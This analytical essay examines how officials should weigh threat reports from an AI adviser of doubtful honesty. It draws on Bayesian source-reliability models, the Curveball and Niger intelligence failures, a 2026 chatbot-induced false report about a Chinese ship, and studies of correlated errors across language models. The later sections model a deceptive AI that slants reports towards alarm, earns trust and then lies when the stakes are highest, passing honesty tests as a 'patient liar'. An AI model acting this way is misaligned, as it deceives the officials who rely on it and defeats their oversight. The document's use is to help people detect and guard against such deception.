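| Change | Danger after alarm | Honesty after alarm | Danger after reassurance | Honesty after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Honesty starts at 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Honesty starts at 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Danger starts at 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
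| Danger starts at 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Dishonest AI raises the alarm 50% of the time | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Dishonest AI raises the alarm 5% of the time | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

Initial trust in the AI strongly affects how much an alarm should raise concern about the rival, but hardly affects how much a reassuring report should lower it. If two ministers initially put the probability that the AI is honest at 0.5 and 0.9, they would put the probability of a threat at 0.43 and 0.68 respectively after an alarm. After a reassuring report, their estimates would be nearly the same.

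Whether a report increases or reduces the AI's credibility depends on how often a dishonest AI would give an alarm. If the initial probability of danger is 0.3, an alarm reduces the AI's credibility when a dishonest AI would give one more than 34% of the time, and increases it when the rate is lower. In the last row, the dishonest AI prefers calm, so an alarm is nearly as strong evidence of danger as one from a trusted source, while a reassuring report reduces the AI's credibility. A cabinet that has no idea which way a dishonest AI would lean can average the two rates of 95% and 5%, which gives the 50% row for a first report. In that row, an alarm slightly reduces the AI's credibility and a reassuring report slightly increases it.

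### Two models of a doubtful source

The worked example adapts a model that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003. In Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare it with a later one by Erik Olsson. Bovens and Hartmann allow for only two kinds of source. A reliable source never errs, and an unreliable one reports "yes" with a fixed probability *a*, whatever the truth is. If the claim starts with probability *h* and the source is reliable with probability *r*, then after a "yes" the source is reliable with probability

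*r*′ = *hr* ÷ [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*].

This is higher than *r* only if *h* is greater than *a*. If an unreliable source in effect tosses a coin, its "yes" raises our trust in the source when the claim is plausible and lowers it when the claim is implausible. If an unreliable source says "yes" 95% of the time, an alarm can raise our trust only if we were already more than 95% sure of the danger.

In the model, a reliable source is never wrong, so a source that contradicts itself even once must be unreliable. If it answers "yes, no, yes" to the same question, trust in it falls to zero. That is too harsh for intelligence work, where an honest analyst may change her mind when new pictures arrive, so the worked example lets the honest AI be wrong one time in ten.

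Olsson's model, developed with Staffan Angere, spreads our belief about a source over every level of reliability from 100% down to 0%. A source at 0% is always wrong, so anything it claims is evidence for the opposite. We revise our belief in a source's claim with Barnett's formula for an unbiased source, then shift our trust towards the levels of reliability that fit what we already believed. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) gives the example of someone telling you that the earth is flat. Under the model, you should then think it very slightly more likely that the earth is flat, and think the speaker less reliable than before.

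People do something like this without instruction. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues gave volunteers short scenarios. In one, Michael, either a specialist nurse or a drug addict, recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a bad cough. On a scale from 0 to 10, reliable speakers raised belief in their claims by about 1.8 points, and unreliable speakers lowered it by about 0.7. Expected claims also raised a speaker's rated reliability by about half a point, and unexpected ones lowered it by about 1.1. When the team repeated the study with new participants, the effect of unexpected claims was unclear, but the other effects held.

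In another experiment with 416 people, the team never mentioned reliability. Participants rated a neutral claim higher, by about 0.6 points, if the same speaker had earlier said something expected rather than unexpected.

These results fit Olsson's model better, because people took an unreliable speaker's word as evidence for the opposite. But an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supported Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise a source's reliability. For the cabinet, which model describes people best matters less than the fact that Michael's listeners did not know whether he was right about the valium. Collins and colleagues point out that the listeners were judging him on a *likely* track record, which consisted of their own expectations. Officials who learn about the rival mostly from the AI will be tempted to judge the AI in the same way.

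Both models also assume that the evidence is the source's own statement. The same team distinguishes this from passing on evidence, as a doctor does when she reads out a laboratory result. The AI in the running case does both. It gives its own estimate of the threat, and it passes on someone else's words when it translates an intercept. The worked example covers the estimate. For a translation, the cabinet would also need to ask how much the intercept would prove if the translation were faithful.

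### How first impressions persist

We can judge a pregnancy test by checking its results against who later has a baby. Merdes and colleagues call this outcome-based trust and contrast it with trust based on whether a report fits what we already believe. The cabinet can sometimes check outcomes, but until the rival attacks or withdraws, it mostly has to rely on the second method.

Merdes and colleagues tested how well the second method works, building on simulations of Olsson's model in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018). They simulated a listener who received ten reports from one source about a yes-or-no question. The listener started undecided, with an average trust in the source of about two thirds. They varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 100% and ran each setting a thousand times. Listeners who revised their trust after each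 report did about as well as those who never changed it, and neither kind could identify a consistent liar. The first false reports pull the listener's belief towards the falsehood. Later false reports fit that belief, so they raise the listener's trust in the liar.

When the researchers told listeners how often claims of that kind are true, the listeners' trust came closer to the source's real reliability, at least for claims that were nearly always or nearly never true. But their beliefs about the claim itself improved only modestly. For those extreme cases, they relied so heavily on the frequency that they almost ignored the reports.

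Part of the difficulty is keeping track of how the two judgments are linked. Before the first alarm, the cabinet saw no connection between the rival's danger and the AI's honesty. Afterwards, the probability that the rival is dangerous is 0.79 if the AI is honest and still 0.30 if it is dishonest. The cabinet loses this link if it records only the overall probabilities, 0.52 that the rival is dangerous and 0.46 that the AI is honest, and starts from those the following week. A second alarm then raises its estimate of the danger to 0.65, when the correct figure is 0.56.

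Losing the link also makes the order of reports matter. One alarm and one reassuring report should cancel out and leave the estimated danger at 0.30. If the cabinet keeps only the averages, its estimate ends at 0.16 when the alarm comes first and 0.29 when the reassuring report does, although the order carries no information about the rival in this example. The cabinet can avoid this by keeping every past report and recalculating from the beginning. Merdes and colleagues think this is unrealistic for a person, but a government that keeps files could do it.

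Even when the ministers calculate correctly, their initial trust in the AI still affects their conclusions. Merdes and colleagues note that our starting view of a claim matters less as evidence comes in, whereas our starting trust in the source does not "wash out". In the running case, after one alarm, the minister who began with a 0.9 probability that the AI is honest puts the probability of danger at 0.68, and the minister who began at 0.5 puts it at 0.43. After ten alarms, they put it at 0.73 and 0.40, so they are further apart even though they have read the same reports and reasoned correctly.

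The same evidence may even move ministers' beliefs in opposite directions. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, by Henderson and Gebharter, considers two people who see the same mixed evidence and update correctly on models like Bovens and Hartmann's. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if they trust the sources differently, but not if they differ only in their starting views of the claim. Suppose two ministers both put the danger at 30%, then read a warning from the AI and a reassuring cable from the embassy. If they trust the two sources differently, one could become more worried and the other less.

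Discussion does not always fix this. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated groups of 50 people who shared their conclusions and revised their trust as they went. With evidence that was right about two thirds of the time, sharing usually helped groups settle on the truth, but some groups split into lasting camps. Once members distrusted the other camp enough, they took its reports as evidence for their own side. The simulated people had no pride or party loyalty, so only the way they updated caused the split.

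Real officials also have leanings, and *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows how even a slight one can lead people to misjudge their sources. The people in its model never learn the truth, so they judge each source by how well it agrees with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. Suppose an official's own sense of the rival has a correlation of only 0.1 with the facts. Her correlation with a perfect source would then also be only 0.1. A worthless source that shared her slight lean towards alarm might have a correlation of 0.05 with her views, and she would think it half as accurate as a perfect one. The less she knows independently about the rival, the less shared bias it takes to mislead her. The paper also finds that such people can become overconfident in their own judgment.

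Starting from suspicion has its own risks. Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, argue that people overestimate how much they can learn when they are unsure of both a claim and its source. Their theory predicts that first impressions of credibility cause lasting disagreement, and that too little trust is hard to undo. A cabinet that stopped trusting an honest AI after one surprising alarm might keep discounting its warnings even after several proved accurate.

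### The objection that nobody knows these probabilities

An official could fairly object that these figures are invented. Nobody has measured how often a dishonest AI would raise a false alarm about a neighbour's army, and there is no set of similar cases from which to estimate it. The simulations strengthen the objection because they show how much depends on the starting level of trust. Merdes and colleagues cite a related point by the philosopher James Hawthorne, that Bayesian accounts of science need scientists to agree on how probable each theory makes the evidence, and that without a solid basis for that agreement the method has little justification.

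So a cabinet should not record the danger as 0.52, but it cannot avoid the problem by declining to estimate. Acting on 0.79 assumes that the AI is certainly honest, and staying at 0.30 assumes that its alarm provides no evidence. If a dishonest AI's alarms are unrelated to the truth, anyone unsure whether the AI is honest should choose a figure between the two. Without that assumption, the right figure could be below 0.30, because a dishonest AI might raise alarms mainly when the rival is harmless.

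The example also assumes that the rival's danger and the AI's honesty start out unrelated. Merdes and colleagues defend this assumption for most claims. Vaccines, for example, do not affect the honesty of people who talk about them. The assumption is less safe here because a rival planning an attack has more reason to tamper with the AI. Officials who take tampering seriously should treat the AI as more likely to be dishonest if the rival is dangerous, and should therefore trust reassuring reports less.

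An alarm is evidence that the AI is dishonest if a dishonest AI would have been more likely to raise it than an honest one. Officials can often judge this from what the AI's training rewarded, or from who would benefit from the alarm, without estimating either probability.

The cabinet can also calculate how much it would have to trust the AI for an alarm to imply a given probability of danger. With the other figures as before, it must start out at least 66% sure that the AI is honest for an alarm to make the danger more likely than not, 89% sure for the danger to reach two in three, and 97% sure for it to reach three in four. Ministers may not know whether their trust in the AI is nearer 60% or 80%, but they probably know whether it is as high as 97%. It is lower than that if their officials have asked for the AI's logs because they distrust it.

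## Dependence on a single source, and sources that only look separate

Ministers who only half trust the AI's alarm will want to know whether anything else supports it. Suppose the next weekly estimate cites four sources: an intercepted order, a satellite picture of a fuel depot, a cable from an allied intelligence service, and a website whose volunteers count military trains. The AI translated the order, chose the picture and summarised the website. The ally wrote its cable after reading the AI's translation, which the state had shared. If the AI mistranslated the order, the translation and the cable contain the same mistake, and the AI may have picked the picture and the website because they fitted it.

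### Why a count of sources can mislead

Two sources are independent if their errors are unrelated once the truth is fixed. Agreement alone doesn't show that they are dependent, because two good sources will usually agree with the facts and therefore with each other. Suppose the rival is only holding a military exercise, but the AI reports an attack. The AI and the embassy's military attaché are independent if the AI's error makes her no more likely to report an attack too. If she reads the AI's estimate every morning before writing her own, it probably does make her more likely to.

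For numerical estimates, a formula gives the cost of dependence. Let *n* sources estimate the same quantity, such as the number of battalions near the border. Each estimate's error has the same variance σ², which measures how widely the errors scatter. Every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. The average of the *n* estimates then has an error variance of

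σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] ÷ *n*.

For independent estimates it would be σ² ÷ *n*. The effective number of estimates is the number of independent ones whose average would be just as precise:

Effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Ten estimates correlated at 0.8 are worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2 independent ones.

| Number of estimates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
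| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The effective number of estimates never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, however many the cabinet collects, and that limit is 1.25 when the correlation ρ is 0.8. Ninety more estimates of the same kind would add almost nothing, whereas one independent estimate from the attaché could raise the effective number from 1.2 to 2.2. That increase requires the analysts to give her estimate nearly as much weight as the other ten combined. If they simply average all eleven, the effective number is about 1.5.

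The formula assumes equally accurate sources and leaves out any bias they share. If every source overcounts by 20 battalions on average, the average of their counts will still be about 20 too high, even if their remaining errors are uncorrelated. A shared bias can therefore make a set of sources worth even less than the formula suggests.

### Circular reporting and the two grades

Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when one report reaches an analyst by several routes and so appears to confirm itself. The ally's cable in the running case is an example. This can happen even when everyone who handles the information is honest, and it is hard to detect because intelligence services conceal their sources.

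Several reports can also share an origin without any circular reporting. Before the Iraq war, a foreign service supplied the CIA with reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The WMD Commission examined this and other American intelligence failures on Iraq, and found in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the three original reports rested on forged documents. International inspectors spotted the forgery at once. American agencies had access to the documents from early October 2002 but took more than six months to examine them. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, so checking the date against a calendar could have exposed the problem. Comparing the three reports with one another would not have exposed it, because all three rested on the forged documents.

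Many services try to prevent such mistakes by grading each report twice. NATO forces use a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. A report might get B5 if a source with a good record passes on an improbable rumour, or E1 if other sources confirm a known liar's story. The separation is useful because a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. But it works only if the two grades rest on different evidence. The letter should come from the source's record and access to the facts, and the number from a comparison with other information.

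If the AI proposes both grades, this safeguard largely disappears. It would base the letter on how well earlier intercepts from the same telephone line had held up, judging from its own translations. It would base the number on other reports it had selected. The cabinet would see "B2" and take it for two separate judgments, when one error in the AI could have raised both.

Another gap is that the letter grade applies only to the rival's officer on the telephone, and nobody has graded the AI that translates his words for the cabinet. The officer may deserve a B while the translation deserves an F, which means "reliability cannot be judged". People would have to grade the AI as a separate source, using evidence it did not supply.

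One of the two grades can also determine the other when no AI is involved. Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, describes the US Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) view that analysts alone should judge whether a source is genuine. In effect, analysts counted a source as valid if his information matched other material. The letter grade for the source then follows from the number grade for his information, and a source who tells analysts what they already believe gets good grades for both.

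### How one man came to look corroborated

In November 1999, an Iraqi arrived in Munich and asked for asylum. He told the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. American officials knew him by the code name Curveball.

The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, controlled all access to Curveball. It refused to let American officers question him, saying he would not speak to Americans, and later refused to give the CIA the original transcripts. He spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans translated his words into German, and the DIA translated the German into English. Only one American met him before the invasion of Iraq, a DIA official who suspected that he was an alcoholic and was not sure he was who he claimed to be.

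The DIA's branch for human sources passed on almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Its officials told the commission that they had considered the branch a mere "conduit", with no duty to check him. The commission agreed that the lack of access made checking harder, but held that professional officers should have tried anyway. An AI translator is in a similar position if everyone treats it as a conduit and nobody asks what it adds.

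American confidence grew as Curveball's reports piled up. In December 2000, an intelligence report cited "credible reporting from a single source" but said it could not be confirmed that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001, the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. In September 2002, the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units, and a month later the National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment, expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Other evidence contributed, including civilian factories with possible military uses and old stockpiles that Iraq had not fully accounted for. But the claim about mobile plants was instrumental, and it came mainly from Curveball. More reports from him could add detail, but if he had invented the story,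 all of them would be wrong.

Analysts did think that he had support, because three other people had provided one report each about mobile facilities.

| Source | Report | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A second asylum seeker | Iraq had transportable production facilities (June 2001) | He took it back in October 2003, and the DIA never recalled or corrected the report |
| A man linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories | The DIA warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but analysts used his report again from July |
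| A fourth source | Iraq had fermentation units on trucks and railway cars | The commission judged that he too "proved problematic" |

Analysts had some excuse for counting the asylum seeker, who had not yet changed his story at the time of the estimate. They had much less excuse for counting the exile group's man, because the DIA had issued a warning about him. But the DIA had not recalled the report, which stayed in the files and looked as sound as before. Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the warning, and on 5 February 2003 he told the United Nations Security Council that other sources had "corroborated" the eyewitness account.

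Two further checks seemed to provide outside support. A CIA message of December 2002, discussed in an analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, listed as confirmation that American contractors had replicated the design Curveball described, and added "(it works)". The replication showed that such a plant could be built, but not that Iraq had built one. After the invasion, American forces found two trailers, and officers showed photographs of them to Curveball, who identified components like those he had described earlier. He was checking his own account, as the AI would be if asked to check its own forecast. The CIA announced in May 2003 that the trailers were probably biological weapons plants, but the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found that they were almost certainly designed to produce hydrogen.

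The error also spread to other subjects. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* quotes an analyst as saying that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" the confidence about biological ones. A reader who saw the two conclusions side by side would not have known that the chemical one depended on the biological one.

### Who doubted Curveball

Doubts about Curveball existed before Powell's speech, but the participants disagree about who heard them. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, said that a German representative privately warned him in autumn 2002, and that he later told the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, that the source was probably a fabricator. McLaughlin (2005) said he did not know this before the speech and would never have allowed the material if he had. Tenet also denied knowing. According to Tenet,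 the German representative later said he had only called Curveball a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even this milder warning should have kept the word "corroborated" out of the speech. Prados finds both denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

McLaughlin, the deputy director, did ask the senior weapons analyst on the subject about the source, Curveball, and she reassured him. But her unit had already used Curveball's claims in the National Intelligence Estimate and would have been embarrassed if they had been discredited, so her reassurance was not an independent check.

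The commission concluded that heavy reliance on Curveball was the main reason the agencies had misjudged Iraq's biological weapons. It accepted that lying sources sometimes fool intelligence services, and mostly criticised how the agencies had handled him. In its summary findings, it called the DIA's failure even to try to validate him "a major failure in operational tradecraft" and described the analysts as "unduly wedded" to a source who supported their assumptions. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's programme in the early 1990s, partly because Iraq had deceived them, and they did not want to be deceived into underestimating it again.

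The faction may never get the kind of answer that settled this case, which came from inspectors searching an occupied country.

Curveball was one person whose story seemed to have several supporters. A rival can also make sources agree by controlling several at once, as Soviet intelligence did with agents who appeared to work for the West.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

An AI can also make one weak inference look like an ordinary, well-supported report. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) gives CNN's account, dated 18 September 2026, of a case from that spring, during the war with Iran. A report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it.

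The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which recounts CNN's story, the analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

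Both uses of AI hid how thin the evidence was. The chatbot produced the apparent agreement between two kinds of source, public records and intercepts, by interpreting them together. The second use then put the result in a familiar report format, which Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, says apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. An officer who received it had no obvious reason to ask whether a person had reached the conclusion.

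Officials caught the error shortly before the operation, when military aircraft were already in the air. They looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had used AI, and traced the claim to the chatbot's mistake. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026) notes that the story does not identify the AI system. It may have been a commercial chatbot or a government one.

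Officials have not publicly explained what happened. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to CNN's questions. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP, the news agency whose report The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

As far as CNN's account shows, this was an ordinary error, and it may not be rare. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources knew of comparable mistakes and said the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching them. The prospect of boarding a Chinese ship in wartime was also an unusually strong reason to check again, and a false sentence in a routine weekly summary might not have been rechecked.

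If officials had never withdrawn the report, it might also have stayed in the same government databases, where the next chatbot asked about the ship could have found it and cited it as support. The fabricator's report on Iraq survived in much the same way, except that people had to find and reuse it.

The press coverage of the incident needs some of the same caution. At least seven other outlets carried the story within three days, and all seven relied on CNN. They still disagree on details. Ynet places the analyst at Special Operations Command and the original intelligence with its Pacific branch, while Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst in the Pacific branch. CNN itself had four anonymous sources. In the passages that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, all four describe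 the plan to intercept the ship, but only two describe the boarding party and only two describe the aircraft, with one source describing both. Four sources are stronger evidence than one, but a reader cannot tell whether they saw the events separately or heard about them at the same meeting.

### How often different models make the same mistake

An agency worried about relying on one AI can buy several, as the CIA plans to. Whether this gives it independent judgments depends on how often different models make the same mistakes, which researchers have measured.

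The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covers 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on about 12,000 questions in a second collection. It measures how often two models agree on questions that both got wrong, because good models often agree simply by both being right. In the first collection, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

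Models would be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than random picking predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too. But tempting answers don't easily explain why models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, or why more accurate models did, even when they came from different companies. In the first collection, the regression implies that two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy shared wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two average ones. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. In the second collection, coming from the same company added about 7 points and higher accuracy about 5. So a second vendor helps somewhat, but an agency that buys the best model from each vendor may lose much of the benefit.

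Company names don't reliably show which models are related. Two models in the first collection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Threat estimates resemble forecasts more than exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The average hardly changed after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. By the effective-number formula, the three forecasts were worth about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for human forecasters, at which three people's forecasts would be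 worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones.

The real gap may be smaller, because the human range comes from earlier research and some questions surprise everybody more than others. If an event with a 10% chance happens, every sensible forecaster will be wrong in the same direction, and their errors will correlate even if they have never met. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, but newer evidence points the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), from October, found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

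The Colombian test also shows why voting does not solve the problem. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had each been right only 75% of the time but made unrelated errors, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time. At least one of the 15 gave the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but someone who does not know the law cannot tell which model was right. The cabinet would have the same difficulty if one AI in a panel disagreed with the rest about the rival.

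All these tests measured ordinary mistakes on questions with known answers, and none used intelligence reports. They did not measure whether models from different companies would share an objective that their developers never intended. Similar training could plausibly produce similar faults, such as a habit of sounding rigorous, but the 0.77 correlation in forecasting errors does not measure how likely that is. Still, given these figures, the faction cannot assume that a second AI would be an independent check on the first just because it comes from a different company.

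### Ten copies of one analyst

Copies of a single model are a more extreme case. An agency can run the same model ten times, call one copy the naval analyst, another the economist and a third the sceptic, and present the cabinet with a vote of nine to one. Because the copies have the same training, any blind spot or objective it produced is probably in all of them, even though they may write in different styles and stress different facts. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and others on computer code, which found that one model's output stayed similar even when the instructions or randomness settings were changed.

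The running case shows how much this matters when honesty is in doubt. The table gives the probability of danger after every AI the cabinet consults raises the alarm, using the figures from the earlier alarm example, including its starting probability of 0.3.

| Who raises the alarm | One alarm | Two alarms | Ten alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AIs whose honesty and errors are unrelated | 0.52 | 0.74 | Above 0.99 |
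| Copies of one AI that make unrelated ordinary errors | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Copies of one AI that always give the same answer | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Ten alarms from truly separate systems would make the danger almost certain, but ten from copies leave the cabinet about as sure of it as the first alarm did, because either all the copies are honest or none of them is. The middle row matches the earlier result for one AI that raised the alarm ten weeks running, since for this purpose ten reports from one AI are equivalent to one report from each of ten copies.

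Real copies probably fall between the last two rows, depending on what they read. If each copy translates a different batch of intercepts, noise on one recording affects only one copy, so the average is less sensitive to a single bad line. If all ten read the same translation, averaging doesn't provide this benefit. Varying the material therefore reduces the effect of errors in the material but not errors that come from the model.

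Using several copies of an AI can still catch careless mistakes, just as having one AI translate the same recording twice can. If nine copies translate an order as "begin" and one translates it as "be ready", a linguist should listen to the recording.

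## When the source gains from a frightening report

A slanted report serves someone's purpose, whereas models can share mistakes that benefit nobody. Governments have long had to deal with slanted reports from people. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Spies' Lies*, senior officers who want new weapons have traditionally pressed military analysts for estimates that justify the weapons. A minister who knows this will discount the estimate, and an analyst who expects the discount may adjust the next draft to compensate. Economists have worked out how much information can still pass between two such people, and their answer also applies to an AI that could better achieve its objective if the cabinet were frightened.

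### What a slanted adviser can still convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, and whose preferences differ from the decision-maker's by a known amount. The adviser can send any message without penalty or commitment. They proved that such an adviser in effect reports only which of several bands the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more the decision-maker can learn.

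For example, suppose the rival's danger lies anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The cabinet wants to set its level of mobilisation equal to the danger, but a level five points higher would best serve the AI's objective. If the cabinet believed exact figures, the AI would gain by adding five to each one. The cabinet would learn to subtract five, the AI would then gain by adding ten, and soon the cabinet would learn nothing from exact figures. Broad categories stay more informative, because claiming the next category up would usually push mobilisation too high even for the AI's objective.

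| The AI's slant towards alarm | The most informative categories that hold up |
|---|---|
| None | The exact figure |
| 5 points | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 |
| 10 points | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 points or more | 0–100, so the report says nothing |

The boundaries fall where the AI would gain nothing by switching categories. If the true danger is 13.3, an AI with a five-point slant prefers a mobilisation of 18.3. The cabinet would answer a report of "low" with 6.7, the middle of that band, and a report of "medium" with 30. Both are 11.7 points from what the AI prefers.

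The bands are wider at the top, so an AI that leans towards alarm can be fairly precise about a small danger but not about a large one. "High" means only that the danger is above 47, a range that covers more than half the scale. The AI gains nothing on average from its slant, because the cabinet adjusts for it. Both sides would do better if the AI could commit to reporting exact figures.

The cabinet in the running case has a harder problem than the reader in the model, because it doesn't know how large the AI's slant is or which way it leans. But its problem may be easier in one respect. The adviser in the model changes its message whenever the reader changes the discount, but an AI with a fixed habit of adding five points would not, so officials could measure that habit on cases they had checked themselves and subtract it. This would stop working if the developers kept training the AI on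 officials' reactions, since the habit might then grow to offset the discount, even if the AI didn't plan it.

### An adviser who waits

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considered a decision-maker who doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy and can judge only by the adviser's behaviour. An adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, so even an enemy has a reason to provide it, until the enemy would gain more by choosing to "cash in" on that credibility.

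The enemy dislikes that every true report helps the decision-maker, but true reports also preserve his chance to tell a more valuable lie later. He lies when the gain from lying today exceeds the value of still being trusted tomorrow. If continued trust is worth 20 units to him, he won't risk exposure for a lie about bridging equipment that would gain him 2, but he will for a lie that starts a war and gains him 100.

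In *The rational timing of surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod found the same problem in many kinds of deception. He treats double agents, broken codes and new weapons as resources that their owner usually risks revealing by using them, so the owner has to decide whether to use them now or save them for something more important. If the owner chooses well, an adviser's conduct in ordinary weeks is a poor guide to what he will do in a crisis.

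In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) work through a case in which a board hires one of two candidates in each of five rounds. The dull candidate is always worth half a point to the board. The able one is worth a full point if he follows the board's policy and nothing if he follows his own. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that he really shares its policy, so in a single round it would hire the dull candidate.

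With five rounds, the board hires the able candidate for at least the first four. If he is the wrong type, he still follows the board's policy for the first three rounds because he is better off in the job than out of it. In the fourth round he is equally likely to follow the board's policy or his own, and in the fifth he follows his own. Because both types behave identically in the first three rounds, the board's confidence that he is the right type stays at one in three. It rises to one half only if he follows the board's policy in the fourth round, when the wrong type might not have.

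Salonen and Wiberg add that the board benefits from not knowing his type, since an impostor who behaves well is more useful than the dull candidate. A faction could likewise get years of good translations from a misaligned AI. The harm would come in the few decisions where the AI had most to gain from lying, and by then the cabinet would be used to trusting it.

An enemy adviser does even better if honest advisers sometimes make mistakes. Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) describes a later version of Sobel's model, by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, in which advisers have imperfect information. A false report may then be an honest error, so one lie need not end the relationship. An AI that misjudges an invasion could likewise keep its role as an adviser, especially if its intercepts were ambiguous.

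### What fifty correct answers prove

Suppose the officials ask the AI fifty questions that their linguists have already answered from the raw recordings, and the AI gets all fifty right. This is much better evidence than the clerk's record, because people checked the answers without relying on the AI. How much it should raise trust still depends on how a dishonest AI would have answered.

Let *q* be the share of test questions on which a dishonest AI would have lied. Leave ordinary mistakes out, since they cancel if honest and dishonest AIs make them equally often. If the probability that the AI is honest starts at 0.7, then after *k* correct answers it is

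0.7 ÷ [0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − *q*)^*k*].

If a dishonest AI would lie 5% of the time, it has only about an 8% chance of answering fifty questions without a lie, so fifty truthful answers raise the probability that the AI is honest from 0.7 to 0.97. If a dishonest AI would answer every question truthfully, the probability stays at 0.7.

| How often a dishonest AI would lie in the test | After 10 correct answers | After 50 | After 200 |
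|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.97 | Above 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Never | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The difference matters when the AI next raises an alarm. In the earlier example, the chance of danger after an alarm is about three in four if the cabinet trusts the AI at 0.97, but roughly even if it trusts the AI at 0.70. Two ministers who agree on the test results and on everything about the rival could still disagree this much because they have different ideas of how a dishonest AI behaves.

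A minister who has no idea how it behaves might split the 0.3 probability of dishonesty equally between a careless liar that lies 5% of the time and a patient one that never lies in tests. Fifty correct answers then raise the probability of honesty to 0.81, and further answers can never raise it above 0.82. The test has almost ruled out the careless liar, so more than nine tenths of the remaining doubt concerns the patient one. A clean record makes dishonesty less likely overall, but any that remains is probably the kind that such tests can't detect.

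Martin and Mercer (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *I'm Sorry Dave*, drawing on the study of human insiders. They suggest that people may over-trust a language model that is nearly always right, and so might miss one very damaging lie.

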